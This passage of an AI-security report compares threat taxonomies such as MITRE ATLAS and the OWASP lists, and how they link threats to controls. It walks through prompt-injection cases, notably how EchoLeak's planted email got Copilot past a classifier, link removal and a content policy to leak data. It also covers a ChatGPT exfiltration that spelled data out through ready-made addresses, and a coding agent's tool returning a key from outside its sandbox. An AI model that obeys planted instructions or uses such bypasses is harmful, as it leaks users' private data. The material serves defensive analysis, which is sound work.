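Unrecognized matches between lists raise the estimate of how many threats are missing. In 376 papers, Iyer and colleagues found 29 different names for one method of generating jailbreaks. Anyone who compares lists by name alone will count many threats twice and get an estimate that is far too high.

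The comparison in *Securing AI Systems* provides a small test of the method. ATLAS had 11 of the guide's 16 attacks, NIST had 14 and they shared 10, so the estimated total is 11 × 14 / 10 = 15.4. Together the two lists had 15, which suggests that they missed less than half an attack. In fact they missed one, adversarial fine-tuning. The estimate was too low, as expected with related lists, but a sample this small can't establish much.

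The answer also depends on what people count. Iyer and colleagues compared their collection of 932 papers with another survey, which cited 26 papers on attacks within their scope. Their collection included only eight of those. By the same formula, there should be about 3,000 relevant papers (932 × 26 / 8), so they had read about a third of them. Yet they found a place in their taxonomy for every technique in the 18 papers they had missed. People can miss most of the papers and still find most of the techniques, because papers keep describing the same attacks.

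Broad entries make it easier to fit everything into a list. Sixty of the 507 attack types each covered at least ten distinct attacks, and the type for altered images covered 126. A new way of altering images would fit there too, so the list wouldn't appear to be missing it.

### Which gaps each grouping can reveal

A missing technique, weakness, asset or harm comes to light in a different way:

| Grouping | How someone finds a gap | What tends to stay hidden |
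|---|---|---|
| Technique | An analyst breaks an incident into steps, and one step fits no entry | Attacks that nobody has tried or noticed; failures without an attacker |
| Weakness | A developer repairs a flaw that no specific entry describes | Flaws that nobody reports; different flaws that share a broad entry |
| Asset | The owner has something with no row, or finds a cell that nobody has analyzed | Things the owner didn't think to list, including other people's property |
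| Harm | Someone suffers a loss that fits no category | Failed attacks; unknown causes of a familiar harm |

Incidents are a good source of new entries for attacker-centric lists because each attack gives the analyst several steps to check. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation found new techniques this way. The steps can also show a gap in the middle of a known attack, as when an analyst can explain how a file reached the assistant and how it left the company but has no entry for what happened in between. Analysts have no such clue for an attack that nobody has seen.

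Gaps in a vulnerability-centric list are easier to overlook if the list has broad parent entries, as CWE does. Before MITRE published CWE-1427 in 2024, an analyst could have filed a prompt injection flaw under its parent, the class for command injection, without noticing that a more specific entry was missing. The sign of a gap in such a list is a general entry that accumulates flaws needing different fixes. The same applies to broad headings in other lists, such as "misuse" in Huwyler's taxonomy.

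Attacks that fit no existing category are also worth keeping and rereading, because they are the most likely place to find the first sign of a missing one. Iyer and colleagues couldn't match 161 of their 2,521 attacks to any type and, after a manual review, dropped them as non-attacks or out of scope, which may be right for most of them.

Of the four arrangements, only an asset-centric grid lets a company look for gaps before anything goes wrong and know when it has finished looking. However, the company can finish checking a grid whose rows list the wrong assets. The grid will also have no row for other people's property, such as the software project in the AISI incident.

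A harm-centric list is a good way to check those rows, because people outside the company can contribute to it. A client who needs a safety notice will think of what happens if it never arrives, even if the security team has thought only about theft. The team can then trace each harm to a cell in the grid. A missing notice traces to the cell for an attacker withholding the assistant's outgoing messages, which the team may have skipped. If a harm fits no cell, the grid needs another row or column.

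## Does an entry lead to a control?

Once a team has found the missing cell, someone has to add a control there. Threat lists usually help by linking each entry to measures that counter it. Without these links, readers learn about the threats but not how to counter them.

The links between threats and controls are not easy to maintain, because one control can counter several threats and one threat can have several controls. A control sits at one point in a system, and many attacks pass through that point. Requiring the mail assistant's user to confirm each attachment counters a planted message, a poisoned tool and the assistant's own mistakes. An attack also passes through several points, so the company can counter the planted message with a mail filter, narrower file access, confirmation or a block on unknown recipients.

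The block prevents the theft, narrower access limits how much the thief gets, and a log only helps someone discover the theft afterwards. A tick for "has a control" in a spreadsheet doesn't show which of these a control does, or whether a filter catches one attack in ten or nearly all of them.

### Mitigations in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS lists controls as "mitigations" and links each one to the techniques it counters. The July 2026 release links 12 mitigations, including user confirmation, narrower permissions and logging, to the technique of invoking an agent's tools. One mitigation, testing the system with controlled attacks, is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques.

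Thirty of the 101 techniques have no mitigation of their own, although two of the 30 have one on a sub-technique. The gap is unavoidable for six of the 30, such as crafting a prompt, because they happen before the break-in and out of the victim's reach. Others are ordinary attacks, such as exploiting a flaw in a public website, for which ATT&CK has its own mitigations.

But the entry for poisoning an agent's tools lists no mitigation either, and neither do its three sub-techniques, one of which attackers have already used. MITRE does advise registries to scan tool packages before listing them, but that advice is in a separate entry on publishing poisoned tools. The problem may mainly be that the first entry doesn't link to this control, though a company that downloads tools would still depend on the registry to scan them.

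The number of mitigations in ATLAS is growing more slowly than the number of techniques. MITRE's September 2025 release had 26 mitigations for 66 techniques, and by July 2026 there were 37 for 101. This isn't necessarily a problem, since one mitigation can serve many techniques. But someone has to consider whether each mitigation applies to each technique, and the number of pairs more than doubled, from 1,716 to 3,737.

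Each link to a mitigation comes with a short explanation but no rating of how well the mitigation works. Some of the mitigations look weak. Against prompt injection, MITRE lists guidelines that tell the model to refuse unsafe inputs, but a prompt injection succeeds by getting the model to follow someone else's instructions instead. For tampering with an agent's configuration, the only mitigation is testing, which can show a company that it needs a control but doesn't stop an attacker by itself.

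A mitigation can also fit a technique without fitting all of its sub-techniques. The parent technique, prompt injection, has seven mitigations, including access controls on the model. Access controls can keep a stranger from typing instructions into a chatbot, but they don't stop an outsider from emailing instructions to the mail assistant, because the outsider never logs in. Indirect injection, the sub-technique that covers the planted message, has only three mitigations of its own: logging, validation and testing. A company that looked up only the parent technique and relied on access controls would wrongly believe its mail assistant was protected.

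### Tables, crosswalks and profiles

The OWASP AI Exchange, which is separate from the OWASP group that compiles the top tens, puts threats and controls in the same document. Its *AI Security Overview* explains that a reader answers questions about a system to find out which threats apply, then clicks on a threat to see its controls. A "periodic table" lists the controls for every threat. The same editors maintain the threats and the controls, so the two are more likely to stay matched than if they were published as separate lists.

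The Exchange also covers who can apply each control, which most lists leave out. A company that uses a hosted model can't retrain it or secure the servers it runs on, but is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, handling of the model's output, and monitoring. A company that runs an outside model itself must also check the model file and patch the platform, and one that trains a model has to secure the training data too. Real products often mix these arrangements, so the Exchange advises companies to record responsibilities for each component.

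Crosswalks suit companies that already follow another framework and don't want to start again. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 entries from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ones from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company with an ISO certificate could look up excessive agency and see which of its existing controls are relevant.

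A link doesn't always lead to a control, though. The 25 frameworks include ATLAS, which is mostly a list of attacks, and the EU's AI Act, which is a law. A developer who follows a link from an OWASP risk to an ATLAS technique finds another description of the problem and must follow a second link to reach a mitigation. The Act may require a company to make a system secure without specifying how.

OWASP also offers a two-way crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor who finds that a company fails a requirement can use it to look up which threats the company is now exposed to. With a one-way table, the auditor would have to search every entry for that requirement.

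The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, maintains a Risk Map developed from material Google donated. It links each risk to controls, to the components of an AI system, and to the people responsible, such as those who build the model or use it in a product. A company that buys its model can therefore use the Risk Map, like the AI Exchange, to find which controls to apply itself and which to ask its supplier about.

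NIST is starting from security outcomes rather than threats. A profile of its Cybersecurity Framework explains what the framework's existing outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of systems, involve in a particular field. NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile for AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on December 16, 2025. According to NIST, it has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first covers the same subject as ATLAS or the OWASP lists. The comment period closed on January 30, 2026, and as of June, the project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

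A profile sets out what a company should achieve and leaves the company to choose the controls. NIST is also writing overlays, which select and adapt controls for AI systems from its general catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* announced that there would be an update on them at a workshop in January 2026. The overlays will probably be more useful to a developer than a profile because they specify controls. But someone who starts with an attack will still need a crosswalk to find the right control.

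### EchoLeak in four kinds of list

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real version of the mail example. The security company Aim found it in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An attacker only had to send an email. The user didn't need to click anything or even open the message, according to Fortune (2025), which called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

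The email contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot read them, it put private information into the web address of an image, and the user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft had defenses along this route. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past each one:

| Defense | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
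| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email's wording evaded it |
| Removal of links to outside addresses | The attack wrote its link in a different format |
| A policy that limits where the page can load content from | The attack went through a Microsoft Teams address that the policy allowed |

A coverage spreadsheet would have shown one control on the input, one on the output and one on data leaving the system. If each stopped 80% of attempts and they failed independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts would get past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the defenses and designs one message to get past all of them.

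People have given EchoLeak several labels, and each suggests different controls. In the table below, "inferred" means the label follows from a list's definitions, though the list's compilers might choose a different one.

| Grouping | Label | Who chose it | Controls it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Zero-click prompt injection | Reddy and Gujral | Filter mail for planted instructions |
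| Technique | Data theft through a displayed response | Inferred from ATLAS | ATLAS lists none |
| Weakness | AI command injection | The official CVE description | Keep instructions separate from the text the model reads |
| Weakness | LLM scope violation | Aim | Stop text from outsiders from influencing what Copilot does with internal data |
| Weakness | Improper output handling | Inferred from OWASP's top ten | Don't load images from addresses the model wrote |
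| Asset | Runtime AI data | Inferred from the AI Defense Matrix | Limit what Copilot can retrieve; check its output for sensitive data |
| Harm | Loss of privacy; commercial loss | Inferred from the MIT repository's domains | Keep less sensitive data; warn the people affected |

The CVE wording, as Aviatrix reproduces it, and Aim's label both describe a flaw, but they suggest different repairs. The CVE's "command injection" suggests cleaning up the input, while Aim's "scope violation" suggests preventing any email from a stranger from affecting how confidential files are handled. The second repair is harder, but it doesn't depend on recognizing a malicious message.

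The technique labels are the least helpful here. Mail filtering is the control that EchoLeak evaded first, and ATLAS lists no mitigations for the way the data got out. MITRE itself has labeled an attack on ChatGPT that looks much the same to the victim. Researchers also planted instructions in an email, but ChatGPT opened the attackers' web addresses with its own tool, so MITRE filed the theft under exfiltration through an agent's tools, which has eight mitigations. In EchoLeak, the user's software made the request, and the technique for that has none.

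The weakness labels lead most directly to a repair, but only Microsoft could make most of the repairs. A company that used Copilot could not change how Copilot displayed images. The asset label is more useful to that company, because it could at least restrict which documents Copilot could access. The harm label adds no control that would have prevented the theft, but it is the only one the company can use to decide how to respond after the documents are stolen.

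Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, sees the attack as another case of the lethal trifecta of private data, material from strangers and a way to send data out. The OWASP AI Exchange warns of the same combination. Listing this combination gives the clearest advice, which is to remove one of the three, even though it isn't purely a technique, a weakness or an asset. For a mail assistant, the easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out.

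Even that control has to cover every way of sending data. In MITRE's ChatGPT case, OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from constructing or modifying web addresses, so that it couldn't write stolen data into one. The researchers got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and position, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by choosing which ones to open. In another ATLAS case, a version of Anthropic's coding agent ran shell commands in an isolated environment with the passwords removed, so an auditor could have truthfully recorded that isolation was in place. But the agent's file-reading tool worked outside that environment and returned an access key.

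### What a coverage percentage counts

Companies like to report coverage as a single percentage, and the grouping can change that percentage a great deal. Suppose a company has a list of ten broad weaknesses, with 50 attack techniques beneath them:

| Number of weaknesses | Techniques under each | Stopped under each | Techniques in total | Stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
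| 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **10** | | | **50** | **16** |

The same controls can give the company four different coverage figures, depending on how it counts. If a weakness counts as covered when the company can stop at least one technique under it, coverage is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If the company must be able to stop every technique under a weakness, coverage is zero. Coverage by technique is 16 out of 50, or 32%. Suppose the same techniques involve five assets, and the company can stop at least one technique for each. Its coverage by asset is then 100%.

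A company that wants to look good will choose broad headings, perhaps without meaning to mislead, because they are also easier to read. Narrow headings don't solve the problem, because the list's compilers decide how finely to divide them. If they split one technique that the company doesn't stop into three, coverage falls from 32% to 31% even though the company's security hasn't changed.

None of these figures reflects how often attackers use each technique. If 45 of the last 50 attempts used the 16 techniques that the company can stop, it can stop 90% of those attempts, even though it covers only 32% of the techniques. But attackers who keep failing may switch to the other 34.

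ATLAS shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Of its 101 techniques, 71 (70%) have a mitigation, and the share falls to about 67% when sub-techniques are included. Three of the 71 have only logging or testing, so a stricter count would be 68. These figures also describe only the list, not whether a company has adopted any of the mitigations.

A coverage figure is informative only if the reader knows which list and edition it refers to, at what level the company counted, and what qualified as a control. If these stay the same, a company can compare its own figures from year to year. Comparing two companies is much riskier, because each has probably made its own decisions about which entries to mark as covered.

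### How crosswalks go wrong

The simplest error comes from renumbering. Excessive agency was LLM06 in OWASP's 2025 list and is LLM03 in the 2026 list. LLM03 was supply chain in 2025. A company that labeled its supplier checks "LLM03" and kept that label after switching to the new list would appear to have dealt with excessive agency. Eight of the ten entries changed number.

Including the year, as in "LLM03:2025", shows which edition's numbering applies, but an entry's scope can also change between editions. The "system prompt leakage" entry became "hidden context exposure" in 2026 and now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents. A company can update the entry number from 7 to 8 and still have a control that protects only the system prompt.

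Splits are harder to handle because no program can convert the old links automatically; someone has to decide which new category each one belongs to. In April 2026, MITRE divided ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Hiding from an alarm now falls under Stealth, and switching it off under Defense Impairment. The distinction helps defenders, since the first calls for better detection and the second for protecting the alarm. ATLAS's July release still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the ATT&CK identifier from before the split.

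Some other changes are easier to follow because MITRE names the replacement when it revokes an ATT&CK entry. In the April release, for example, the industrial technique "Default Credentials" became a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials", and a crosswalk could update that link automatically. MITRE does not name a replacement when it deprecates an entry.

Some crosswalks are wrong from the start. In May 2026, several identifiers in the mappings that Zeltser and Yu publish with the AI Defense Matrix belonged to different threats:

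| Identifier | Name in the matrix, May 2026 | Name in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0034 | Model inversion attack | Cost harvesting |
| AML.T0053 | Compromised software dependencies | AI agent tool invocation |
| AML.T0056 | Embedding inversion attack | Extract LLM system prompt |
| AML.T0057 | LLM meta prompt extraction | LLM data leakage |
| ASI04 | Excessive autonomy | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |

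These mistakes lead to the wrong controls. Someone who trusted the name given for AML.T0053 would scan software packages, while someone who looked up the number in ATLAS would restrict what the agent's tools can do. Both are sensible precautions, but a company that did one could easily record the other as done.

By June, Zeltser and Yu had corrected all five, removed the double numbering of an OWASP risk, and added the version of each list, such as ATLAS 5.6.0 and the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten. These changes made the mappings much more reliable, and the version numbers let a reader tell an error from an outdated link. For example, the June mappings still cite AML.T0019 for publishing poisoned datasets, which was correct for ATLAS 5.6.0, but ATLAS's July release gave that technique a new number.

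A crosswalk that goes through a third list combines the errors of both steps. If 90% of the links from OWASP to ATLAS are right, and 90% of those from ATLAS to a catalogue of controls, then only about 81% of the combined links are right, assuming the errors are independent. A control found this way is therefore worth checking against the original threat.

### Recording all four attributes

If every grouping leads to different controls, compilers could record a technique, a weakness, an asset and a harm for each entry instead of choosing one grouping. The technique would be blank for accidents. Readers could then sort by whichever field they needed. A developer could look up EchoLeak under output handling and a data owner could look it up under documents, and both would find the same entry and controls.

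Some lists already do part of this. The AI Exchange ties threats to six impacts, such as disclosure of training data and manipulation of the model's behavior, and most of these impacts name an asset. ATLAS combines techniques with mitigations and labels for the kind of AI system. CoSAI's Risk Map adds components and the people responsible. AVOIDIT tried something similar for conventional attacks, with five attributes of equal rank.

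An organization like MITRE could probably maintain links from ATLAS techniques to weaknesses, assets and harms, although the usual objection is the work of upkeep. If each of the 101 techniques needed links to three weaknesses, two assets and four harms, there would be 909 links. At ten minutes per link, the first pass would take about 150 hours. ATLAS gained 35 techniques between September 2025 and July 2026, so keeping up would have taken about another 50 hours.

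Links to other people's lists take more work to maintain, because changes to either list can require updates. An earlier version of OWASP's crosswalk, described in OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, had 41 entries and 21 frameworks, which makes 861 possible pairs. The September version has 51 entries and 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 possible pairs, or 48% more. Whenever one of those frameworks publishes a new edition, someone has to recheck up to 51 entries against it. It would therefore make sense for compilers to record attributes in their own words and link only to the few outside lists that readers use most.

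People compiling a list could also save work by linking techniques only to weaknesses, and weaknesses to controls. With 100 techniques, 20 weaknesses and four controls for each weakness, this takes 180 links, while linking every technique directly to four controls takes 400. But this method has the same flaw as the 80% figure, because it would count every technique under a weakness as covered by all of that weakness's controls, including those that stop only two techniques out of ten. It works for suggesting controls to consider but not for measuring coverage.

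Harm is also harder to record than the other attributes, because it depends on whose data the attack reached. EchoLeak might have exposed lunch menus at one company and merger plans at another, and the compilers of a public list can't know which. They could record the technique, weakness and asset, give examples of possible harms, and leave each company to fill in its own. A company that does this only for the threats it faces will have far fewer entries to maintain, and its executives will have a reason to read them.
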